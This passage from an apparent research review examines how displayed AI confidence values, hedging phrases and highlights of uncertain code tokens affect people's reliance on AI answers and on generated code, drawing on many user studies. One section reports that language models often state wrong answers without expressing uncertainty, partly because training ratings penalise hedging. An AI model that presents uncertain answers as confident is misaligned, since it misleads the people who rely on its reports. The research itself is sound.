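A confidence value that separates right answers from wrong ones helps only if it changes what someone does. People may notice the value and judge how far to believe it, follow the AI more often when the value is high, and make better final decisions. Researchers have tested for all three effects, mostly outside programming, and have found that displaying a confidence value often produces one without the others.

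### More selective reliance, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, participants gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's, with a small bonus for right answers and a smaller penalty for wrong ones. Half of the participants also saw how often the AI was right about similar people, in the form "8 times out of 10", and these values were well calibrated.

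The confidence values made participants more selective about when to rely on the AI. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the values switched to its answer more often than those who didn't. Between 50% and 80%, the two groups behaved similarly. Participants who saw no values switched about equally often at every confidence level, even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right. The values had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, although they measured reliance.

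Final decisions were no more accurate when participants saw the confidence values. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and the AI struggled with the same cases. People usually already agreed with the AI when it was confident, so they rarely had anything to gain by switching, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when it was not confident.

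Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is right on 90% of the 50 answers it has high confidence in and 60% of the 50 it has low confidence in. A person answering the same questions alone gets 65 right, and within each half her errors are independent of the AI's. When she can't see the AI's confidence, she follows it in 40% of their disagreements. When she can, she follows it in 60% of disagreements where its confidence is high and 30% where it is low.

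| | Both find the same questions hard | They find different questions hard |
|---|---|---|
| Her accuracy alone where the AI's confidence is high | 80% | 60% |
| Her accuracy alone where the AI's confidence is low | 50% | 70% |
| Right answers without confidence values | 69 | 69 |
| Right answers with confidence values | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| Right answers with the best policy | 75 | 80 |

Her reliance becomes equally selective in both columns. If she and the AI find the same questions hard, she gains only half a correct answer, because the AI is more accurate than she is at both confidence levels and she would do best to always follow it. If they find different questions hard, she gains 3.5 correct answers, and she would do best to follow the AI only when its confidence is high.

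Zhang and colleagues' participants were closer to the left-hand column, since they were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by removing marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI's inputs and telling them it had been removed. This made no clear difference to the overall accuracy of their decisions, perhaps because it lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could easily have missed a gain of one or two percentage points.

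Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, made the same comparison with 94 people and a similar income task. The AI's confidence averaged 90% on ten of the 20 cases, and it got nine of them right. On the other ten, its confidence averaged 60%, and it got six right. Again, seeing the confidence values made no significant difference to people's accuracy. People who saw them over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more, so the values seem to have made them follow the AI less in general.

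Papantonis and Belle (2023) report a more favourable result in *Why not both?*, where 112 people predicted salaries using the same census data. Confidence values were enough to improve performance, while explanations helped people understand the model. The choice of cases may explain the difference. They picked 56 cases, a quarter for each combination of high or low model confidence and high or low human confidence. In half of the cases, then, confidence tended to be high for either the model or the person but not both. A confidence value is more useful there than when the model and the person struggle with the same cases.

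### Percentages and frequencies

A confidence value can also fail because people don't know how to use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 photos showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict, and answered again. One group saw no confidence value, one saw the model's raw confidence as a percentage, one saw a calibrated percentage, and one saw the calibrated value as a frequency. For a confidence of 72%, this last group read that out of 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 harmless and be right about 51 of them.

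The group that saw the AI's confidence as frequencies switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001), but neither group that saw percentages did. Cao and colleagues attribute this to people finding frequencies more intuitive, but the frequency group didn't report understanding the values any better than the others did.

The format may also have worked by exaggerating differences in confidence. It applies the percentage twice, since 72% of 100 is 72 and 72% of 72 is about 51. Confidence of 90% becomes 81 correct verdicts out of 100 and 60% becomes 36, so a reader who compares the final numbers sees a gap of 45 points instead of 30.

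No format reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and participants had been right at first, they switched to the wrong answer in 46 of 86 cases:

| Display | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|
| No confidence value | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

The differences between formats are not significant, and with so few cases they could be due to chance. The AI also made only three mistakes, with raw confidence of 94%, 82% and 64%. In the 94% case, 86% of participants had given the right answer before they saw the AI's. Participants who relied on the AI's confidence would have been more likely to abandon a right answer in that case. Overall, participants were right 53% of the time alone and 67% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They would therefore have done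 better by following it more often, provided they could still reject its confident mistakes.

### When the displayed value is wrong

In the first city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, most participants didn't notice when an AI's confidence was too high or too low. The AI was right 70% of the time whatever confidence it showed. Participants judged ten practice photos without feedback, then said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Most thought the confidence was about right. Only 29% recognised the underconfident AI and 26% the overconfident one, fewer than the third expected from guessing.

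It still affected their behaviour. During practice in the second experiment, participants also received feedback and were told which kind of AI they had. In both experiments, participants then judged 30 photos without feedback.

| Average confidence shown | Support during practice | How often people took the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 11.9 |
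| 80% | No | 69.6% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 8.0 |

Without support, people took the overconfident AI's advice far more often than the underconfident AI's, although the overconfident AI was no more accurate. Their reported trust in the AI barely differed between groups, so a survey of attitudes alone would not have shown the effect.

Only about three quarters of the participants with support described the AI's confidence correctly, even though the researchers had told them the answer. Ideally, participants would have used this information to correct the confidence values, for example by subtracting about ten points from the overconfident AI's, and would have followed the underconfident AI more than its values suggested. Instead, they took the overconfident AI's advice much less and the underconfident AI's advice hardly more. They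 also lost trust in the AI's answers, which suggests that they treated a misleading confidence value as a sign that the AI was bad at the task.

These experiments are good evidence that wrong confidence values do harm, but they don't establish that right ones help, because every participant saw a value. "Calibrated" also has a weak meaning here. The researchers set the average to 70% and let individual values vary from it by up to 15 points, which doesn't guarantee that right answers got higher values than wrong ones.

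### Doubt in words

Chatbots can express confidence in ordinary language, which people may find easier to interpret than a number. In the interviews in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), most participants preferred a percentage to labels such as "high" or "low", although they often found a label sufficient for simple questions. The interviews also suggest that people understand the numbers poorly, since several participants switched between conflicting ideas of what AI confidence meant during a single interview.

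The best evidence that expressing uncertainty in words can change decisions comes from *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine used a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers. Accuracy seems to have improved because participants followed fewer wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

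Agreeing with a model less often helps people only if they would otherwise agree with it too much. If a very accurate model hedged every answer, its users would do worse. A hedging phrase, like a low confidence score, is useful only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available language models tended not to express uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Newer models may do better, but part of the cause is how people judge text. The researchers also found that the human ratings developers use to train models were biased against answers that express uncertainty. Training on such ratings could teach a model not to express uncertainty.

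Zhou and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on answers whether or not a phrase marked them as certain. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result if people treat an answer without such a phrase as confident. Adding "I'm certain" would then change little, while "I'm not sure" would give them new information.

The rest of an answer can affect people's confidence too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

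Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between people and the model. The *calibration gap* is the difference between their calibration errors. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well their confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve. In further experiments, the researchers varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. When they selected the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps were narrower than with the default explanations, but people's calibration error was still generally higher than the model's.

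The result is promising because people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more doubtful. But the researchers applied the selection rule after collecting the data, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a model that always used the rule to choose its wording. The result also covers only what people believed about the answers, and someone who correctly gives an answer a 60% chance of being right may still use it.

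People who trust a model less don't always rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to supporting evidence. The interface didn't display confidence but had a similar aim. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model didn't differ significantly (p = 0.313). One explanation in the paper is that people trusted the transparent interface more while trusting the model less. The study could also have missed a modest change in reliance because it had so few participants. Still, the result is almost the reverse of Li and colleagues', in which reliance changed but reported trust did not.

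### Self-confidence

People weigh an AI's confidence value against their confidence in their own answer. Cao and colleagues found that the more confident people were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's. Each extra point of self-confidence on a 100-point scale reduced the odds of switching by about 4%, so 20 extra points cut the odds by more than half.

People often don't use the advice they are shown. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) ran experiments with over 1,100 people on tasks such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. Participants moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were of it, then could move it again after seeing advice. They changed their responses only 34% to 54.5% of the time, depending on the experiment. The paper proposes that people first decide whether to use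 advice, then how far to move towards it. The main features of a case that affected their response were their own confidence, the confidence of the advice, and whether the advice agreed with their first answer.

Participants' beliefs about the adviser mattered too. The advice was identical, but some thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from people. For paintings, where most expected an AI to do better than the average person, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. People who changed their answer moved it about equally far under either label. An accurate confidence value may therefore not help someone who has already decided that the AI is bad at the task.

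Self-confidence is a reasonable guide only if it is accurate, and the theory of human-alignment implies that the way it combines with the AI's confidence matters as well. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, people whose self-confidence was badly calibrated had more over-reliance and more under-reliance. The researchers then tried to improve it. In an experiment with 241 people and no AI, they compared three methods:

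- Participants considered why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence.
- They bet coins on their answers.
- They practised on 20 cases with feedback that compared their confidence with their results.

Considering the opposite, betting and receiving feedback all made people's answers more accurate, but betting didn't significantly improve their calibration. People who got no help felt their self-confidence was more appropriate than people who considered the opposite or received feedback did, but it was actually less appropriate. Developers who feel they know when to check an assistant's code could be wrong in the same way.

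Ma and colleagues chose the feedback method for a final experiment, in which 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence. After the feedback session, people more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They under-relied on the AI less and made more accurate final decisions, but they didn't over-rely on it any less.

Much of this improvement may have come from practice. The feedback group had seen the answers to 20 extra cases, while the other group went almost straight to the task. Before seeing any advice, the feedback group was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Ma and colleagues' measure of under-reliance counts every wrong final answer for which the AI's advice was right, so it falls when people's first answers improve. In cases where people initially disagreed with the AI, accuracy did not differ significantly between the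 groups.

Siding with the more confident party reduced errors when the AI was confident and right or doubtful and wrong, but increased them when the AI was confident and wrong or doubtful and right. Such mismatches between confidence and correctness are common even when confidence is calibrated. In the set of 20 cases from Ma and colleagues' first experiment, the AI was right in six of the ten low-confidence cases and wrong in one of the high-confidence ones.

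Advice can in turn change people's self-confidence. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for an AI's plan. This task is closer to programming than a yes-or-no question is, because people could use parts of the advice and write the rest themselves. They asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time, and more often when they had less confidence in themselves or more in the AI. In 53% of those cases, their final plan was over 80% similar to the AI's on a measure of textual similarity.

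The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in only 15% of the plans by people who had asked for the AI's advice, compared with 30% of the plans by people who worked without it. But the advice made plans more complete. Plans written with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. Neither people's self-confidence nor their confidence in the AI predicted whether they would include the missing step.

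Since these participants chose whether to ask for advice, the less careful ones may have asked more often. Colombatto and colleagues therefore assigned advice at random to another 300 people. Seeing the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. If something similar happens in programming, using an assistant's code could make a developer more confident in her own judgement, whether or not she had checked the code well.

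### When behaviour changed and when it didn't

Showing people an AI's confidence has changed how much they follow it more consistently than it has improved their decisions. In Li and colleagues' experiments, raising or lowering the average confidence value changed how much people followed the AI, even though few noticed that anything was wrong. Such a change helps when it corrects a tendency to rely on the AI too much or too little. Expressions of doubt improved decisions in Kim and colleagues' study because people were accepting too many wrong answers. Exaggerated confidence helped in the earlier experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, where people were following good advice too rarely.

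People seem to follow the AI in the right cases only when its confidence values differ visibly. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band between 50% and 100%, so participants regularly saw both high and low values. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the raw values averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and people who saw percentages ignored the differences. Code models' token probabilities are often even closer together.

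Even when people rely on an AI selectively, their decisions improve only if they have a better alternative when its confidence is low. In most of the experiments with numeric confidence values, the only alternative was the participant's own first answer, which was often no better than the AI's.

A low value also has little effect on people who already agree with the AI. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants changed their answer in 6 of the 375 cases where it matched the AI's, compared with 200 of the 375 where it didn't. When both were wrong, people who saw no confidence value became 13 points more confident after seeing the AI agree. People who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident, but they rarely changed their answers.

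Unlike these participants, developers often have no answer of their own, so there may be no disagreement to make them pay attention to the confidence value. But they can test the AI's answer before they decide. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* expected to use confidence to judge "how much research I should put in myself". Participants in the experiments with numeric values could not test answers, so those experiments don't show whether a low value would lead people to check more carefully.

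## What happens when uncertain parts of generated code are highlighted?

A confidence value for a whole function can help a developer decide whether to look for a mistake. Highlighting single words or lines could also help her find it, as a spell checker does by underlining doubtful words. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out its models, let users colour tokens by their probability, apparently before anyone had tested whether this helps. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of highlighting with another kind and with unhighlighted code.

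The first kind of highlight marks tokens with a low *generation probability*, the paper's term for token probability. The second kind marks tokens with a high *edit probability*, which is how likely a programmer is to change or delete the token. In the paper's example, some code contains the number 1 where it needs −1. Highlights based on edit probability mark the wrong number. Highlights based on generation probability miss it. They mark the function's name instead, because the model could have chosen many other names. The name is harmless, so a programmer who studies it wastes her time.

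Wrong code may also contain few unlikely tokens. Rathnasuriya and Yang looked at the tenth of each program's tokens in which the model was least confident. On their hardest problem set, two of the four models were more confident in these tokens when the program failed than when it passed. Highlighting low-probability tokens could therefore mark a smaller share of wrong code than of correct code.

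### The experiment

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 30 employees of a large US technology company. Each participant did three short Python tasks from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. Each task started from flawed code written by Codex, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Participants did one task without highlights, one with low-probability highlights and one with edit-probability highlights. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks and which highlights went with which task. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run the code and a set of unit tests at any time.

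The researchers got the edit probabilities from nine other programmers, who had corrected the same code earlier, with six of them working on each task. If at least four of the six had changed or removed a token, the tool highlighted it. For the other kind of highlights, the researchers chose a threshold of 0.694, so that both kinds covered about the same amount of text (203 and 205 characters across the three tasks). They covered very different parts of it:

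| Task | Faults in the code | Low-probability highlights | Edit-probability highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ugly Number*: check whether 2, 3 and 5 are a number's only prime factors | Many, including syntax from another language and a wrong function name | Missed the more obvious faults and marked some correct code | The obvious faults and a block that needed deleting |
| *Base 7*: write a number in base 7 | An extra "0" in every output | Correct words such as "if" and "return" | Only the extra "0" |
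| *Most Common Word*: find the most frequent word in a text, ignoring banned words | A type name the code had not imported, and a misused function | The misused function, a comment and some correct code | Only the two faults |

The results favoured the edit-probability highlights, though not on every measure:

| | No highlights | Low-probability highlights | Edit-probability highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
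| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that survived | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens that survived | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Participants finished about a minute sooner with edit-probability highlights than with low-probability ones, a significant difference (p = 0.003). They finished 40 seconds sooner with edit-probability highlights than with no highlights, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). Completion times with low-probability highlights and with no highlights did not differ significantly (p = 0.511). The share of unit tests passed did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.145). Participants added significantly less code with edit-probability highlights than with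 no highlights, but no other pair of conditions differed significantly in the amount of code added.

A token "survived" if the participant left it unchanged. The gap between 35.3% survival for edit-probability highlights and 73.9% for low-probability highlights is significant (p < 0.001), but much of it is expected, because the edit-probability highlights mark tokens that earlier programmers had changed. The same tokens in plain code are a better comparison, and 53.5% of those survived, so highlighting seems to have lowered their survival by about 18 percentage points. Survival of the low-probability tokens was 76.8% without highlights and 73.9% with them, so participants weren't simply editing whatever was highlighted.

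Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that participants kept 87.1% of unhighlighted tokens in code with edit-probability highlights, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in plain code. The plain-code figure includes the faulty tokens, which people often changed. Calculating from the published rates gives about 87% for the remaining tokens in plain code too. The highlights therefore seem to have led participants to edit more of the marked code without making them edit less of the rest.

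### Highlights from an answer key

The edit-probability highlights were based on corrections that six people had already made to the same code. In two of the three tasks, the highlights marked exactly what a participant had to change to pass the tests. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case and present it as a test of whether such highlights could work at all. Even so, participants passed only half of the unit tests. Some said they could see where the problem was but didn't know whether to delete the marked code, add something or rewrite the line.

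The time limit makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. Participants ran out of time in 70% of tasks without highlights, 70% with low-probability highlights and 44% with edit-probability highlights. Without the limit, the differences in time would probably have been larger. The limit also lowered the test results, since everyone who finished *Base 7* or *Most Common Word* in time passed all the tests. On *Ugly Number*, those who finished in time passed every test without highlights, but only 50% with edit-probability highlights and 33% with low-probability ones. These last figures come from very few people, so they may be due to chance.

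In *Base 7*, deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass the unit tests, but the code still failed in one case they didn't cover. Three of the nine participants with edit-probability highlights submitted code with this fault, compared with three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. These rates are too similar to attribute the fault to the highlights. But those who made the mistake with edit-probability highlights took 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 7.53 without highlights and 9.05 with low-probability highlights, so some may have stopped checking after fixing the highlighted spot.

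Highlights can't mark code that is missing, and several participants took unmarked code to be correct. A programmer who used to trust the code too much may then trust the highlights too much instead. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a page of design guidance, presents edit-probability highlights as an example of how to express uncertainty, but warns that attempts to reduce over-reliance can backfire and need testing with real users. (Four of the study's five authors worked at Microsoft.)

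### Can a tool predict edits to new code?

A real assistant can't ask six people to correct each piece of code before highlighting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on the records that companies already keep of how programmers edit suggestions. Because it would learn from those edits, such a model would leave mistakes unmarked if programmers rarely notice them. It might also highlight variable names and other code that programmers change only for taste, as if they were errors.

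Rescaling generation probabilities is easier but doesn't seem to work. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) tried to use a suggestion's average token probability to predict whether programmers would keep it. They used over 24 million suggestions from a small JetBrains code completion model. Programmers accepted 26% of them. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.30 to 0.09, but the skill score was still −0.015, slightly worse than predicting the average acceptance rate for every suggestion. Adjusting the scaling for each user raised the skill score only to 0.02.

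These results concern whole suggestions, and edits to single tokens might be easier or harder to predict. Still, the results imply that an edit model needs other information, such as the surrounding code or what the programmer has just done. Highlights could also come from Gros and Devanbu's line-level probes, which learned from test results instead of people's edits and so don't depend on people noticing errors.

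### What programmers want to see

After the tasks, Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants pictures of other designs. Most reacted badly to a single score for the whole completion, because it wouldn't help them find the error. One said that a low score would make them throw the code away and write their own. That can be a sensible way to use a score, but a single score doesn't help someone who has decided to repair the code.

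Almost all participants rejected exact probabilities shown when they pointed at a token, unlike the chatbot users who preferred percentages to labels. The programmers were short of time and wanted to know where to look first. Shading can show this as well as a number, so several liked the idea of darker and lighter highlights.

Participants also wanted few highlights. "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me," said one, and another had ignored the low-probability highlights because there were so many. Some suggested marking whole lines or blocks. If the model was very uncertain, participants preferred no suggestion to one full of highlights. They asked for a way to adjust the threshold and for explanations of what might be wrong. They disliked highlights that updated automatically as the code changed.

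Thirteen participants ranked the tool with edit-probability highlights first overall, nine the one without highlights, and eight the one with low-probability highlights. These rankings are weaker evidence about highlighting, because each tool came with a different task and people seem to have judged mainly how good the code was. One participant put the edit-probability tool last "by a long shot" and the low-probability tool first because its code worked.

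Later design studies have found similar wishes, but they asked developers about pictures or demonstrations. Koohestani and colleagues interviewed five developers, who said that scores alone gave them too little to act on and that they wanted reasons and adjustable thresholds. The researchers then surveyed 153 developers about two mock-ups with yellow markings. One marked doubtful lines in a panel of generated code, and the other added a warning to inline completions. Both got a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5, and 51% of developers preferred the panel, 37% the inline warning and 11% neither. The paper concludes that developers clearly prefer colours to numbers, but the evidence for this comes from the interviews, since neither mock-up showed numbers.

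Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, held design workshops with 17 practitioners on reviewing changes that span several files. The resulting prototype splits a change into *chunks*, the smallest sets of edits that can go in together without breaking the program or its tests. It also marks lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them in the past, a signal that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. In a survey of 43 practitioners, many wanted traffic-light colours on the chunks to show the model's confidence, and 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort. They had only watched an animated demonstration, so this is an expectation rather than a result. (The researchers had also discarded 54 other responses that appeared to come from language models.)

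### Highlights with alternatives

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have had programmers work with a display of uncertainty. Some related experiments use highlights for other purposes. For example, in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people which parts of a change had most influenced an AI reviewer's recommendation. These highlights were meant to support the recommendation, not to show how uncertain it was.

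*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2023 experiment. It describes an assistant that highlights important choices in the code it generates. The assistant starts from the model's uncertainty about each token. A second model then judges how much each alternative would change the program, so a token is unlikely to be highlighted if the alternatives are only different variable names. When the programmer selects a highlighted token, she sees the alternatives with short explanations and can switch to one of them.

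Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. The researchers chose tasks where the model tended to write insecure code, but didn't tell participants to focus on security. Participants' code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a 31% reduction (p = 0.01). Participants deliberately repaired a vulnerability 42 times, about 30 of them with HiLDe.

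They also worked more slowly, taking an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion from HiLDe and 36 seconds to accept one from the ordinary assistant. In the earlier experiment, edit-probability highlights had saved time. The difference makes sense because those participants could see that their code failed its tests, and the highlights shortened their search for the cause. In the HiLDe experiment, 70 of the 72 solutions passed the tests provided, even though many were insecure, so the highlights gave people a reason to examine code they would probably have accepted.

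It isn't clear how much the highlights contributed. In a password-storage task, every solution written with the ordinary assistant protected the passwords poorly. That assistant had suggested only a single, weak method, while HiLDe's list included stronger ones. Participants may have written safer code mainly because they saw safer options. Those interviewed in the earlier study had thought a list of alternative tokens would be unhelpful, since they could fix a missing colon faster themselves. Alternatives are probably more useful when the programmer doesn't know that a safer method exists.

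HiLDe did not help with every vulnerability. In a task about restricting access to one folder, no HiLDe user fully fixed the vulnerability, but one participant using the ordinary assistant did after reading outside documentation. To find out what highlighting adds, researchers would have to compare HiLDe with a version that offers the same alternatives and explanations without highlighting any tokens.

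## Why do programmers accept AI-generated code that is wrong?

Programmers most easily accept wrong code when it seems to work, as insecure code often does. Several researchers have therefore studied this mistake by giving people security tasks.

The best-known of these experiments is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 33 people solved five tasks with an AI assistant and 14 solved them without one. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Two thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a 2022 model from OpenAI.

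| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |

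The group with the assistant did worse on every task except the last. Nobody copied the assistant's output directly in that task, partly because it repeatedly answered in other programming languages, so the task barely tests acceptance. In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file path began with "/safedir". A path such as "/safedir/../private" passes that check but leads outside the folder.

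On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Within the AI group, people who gave insecure answers reported more trust in the assistant than those who gave secure ones, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 in the folder task, for example. Trust may have led people to check less, but people who knew more about security may also have had better reasons to distrust the assistant. Participants with security experience copied 9% of its outputs in the encryption task, compared with 22% for the others.

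The evidence of harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In a regression that controlled for experience, student status and security training, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task after correction for multiple tests. Across all five tasks, the effect just missed significance (p = 0.056). Tests of specific mistakes gave clearer results, but the paper reports one figure inconsistently. According to the text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of people without it wrote database code that an attacker could hijack (p = 0.041). In the results table, the figure for people without the assistant is 21%, and with that figure the difference would not be significant.

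### Smaller and contrary effects

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a smaller effect with an older, weaker Codex model. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Students with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students had written themselves, and 36% in suggestions they had accepted.

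In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2023), people who had Copilot tended to write more secure code on the harder of two problems, but it made no major difference to security on the easier one. The paper's tentative explanation is that people who struggle with a problem concentrate on finding any solution at all, while Copilot handles security the same way regardless of difficulty.

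In the most recent comparison, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to do one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a newer model than the earlier comparisons used. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

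Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 people with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a standard. All 44 forgot to check that the server's certificate matched its name. Copilot had no significant effect on security or on whether people recognised that their code was insecure. Between 64% and 77% agreed that they had solved the task securely, depending on the task and whether they had Copilot.

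This result doesn't rule out an effect like the one Perry and colleagues reported, because a study can't detect a difference in success rates when everyone in both groups fails. But the result suggests that much of the overconfidence has nothing to do with AI, since the developers who worked alone were overconfident too.

Copilot also greatly improved productivity. In the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 people with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and they took an average of 23 minutes instead of 62. A developer who refused to use Copilot because of its security flaws would have lost this benefit without writing more secure code.

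These assistants are all old, so their rates of insecure code are weak evidence about current ones. The rate was already falling among early versions. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 replication in which 27% of suggestions were insecure, down from 37% in the original study. The reasons people miss errors may still apply after models' error rates change.

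### Complexity and labels

One reason is that complex code is harder to judge. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 people review a code change and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. The code was simple or complex, and the revision was right or wrong and labelled as written by a person or an AI. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. The study found no statistical support for an effect of the label, or for the label changing the effect of complexity.

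The researchers had expected reviewers under a heavier mental load to rely on rules of thumb and accept the code they were given. The result fits that explanation, but careful reviewers could also have missed more errors because errors are harder to find in complex code. In the accept-or-check model, complexity makes checking harder and less effective, so some of the extra wrong acceptances may not be failures of judgement.

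Knowing that code came from an AI did change behaviour in an earlier experiment. For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix errors in three Java projects that Copilot had written. The researchers told half of them where the code came from and tracked everyone's eye movements. The informed group searched more, used Copilot more often and repaired the code better, but also reported a higher mental workload. The uninformed participants often didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

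The two experiments set people different tasks. Tang and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes per project to look for errors, so a warning could influence how they searched. Singh and colleagues' participants made a single decision to accept or reject. Tang and colleagues also chose their prompts so that every piece of code contained errors, which meant extra suspicion could only help. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether informed people would also waste time on correct code or reject it. With 14 people in each group, it is also much weaker evidence about labels than Singh and colleagues' larger experiment.

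Singh and colleagues counted rejections of correct revisions, which they call under-compliance, but the effect they report for complexity is on the acceptance of wrong ones. Both Tang and colleagues and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describe an older study by Huang and colleagues that offers weak evidence of under-reliance. Students reviewed code changes that all came from automatic repair tools, though some were labeled as written by people. They accepted changes with a machine label slightly less often. Since the labels were unrelated to quality, some of those rejections were probably unjustified. Reviewers also say they demand more evidence from AI-written changes, but they may not do so in practice.

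### Judging code by how it looks and whether it runs

AI-generated code often looks competent. Tang and colleagues report that it typically has more comments than code written by people, and that its syntax is stronger than its logic. Comments help a reader understand what the code is meant to do, but the code can still do something else.

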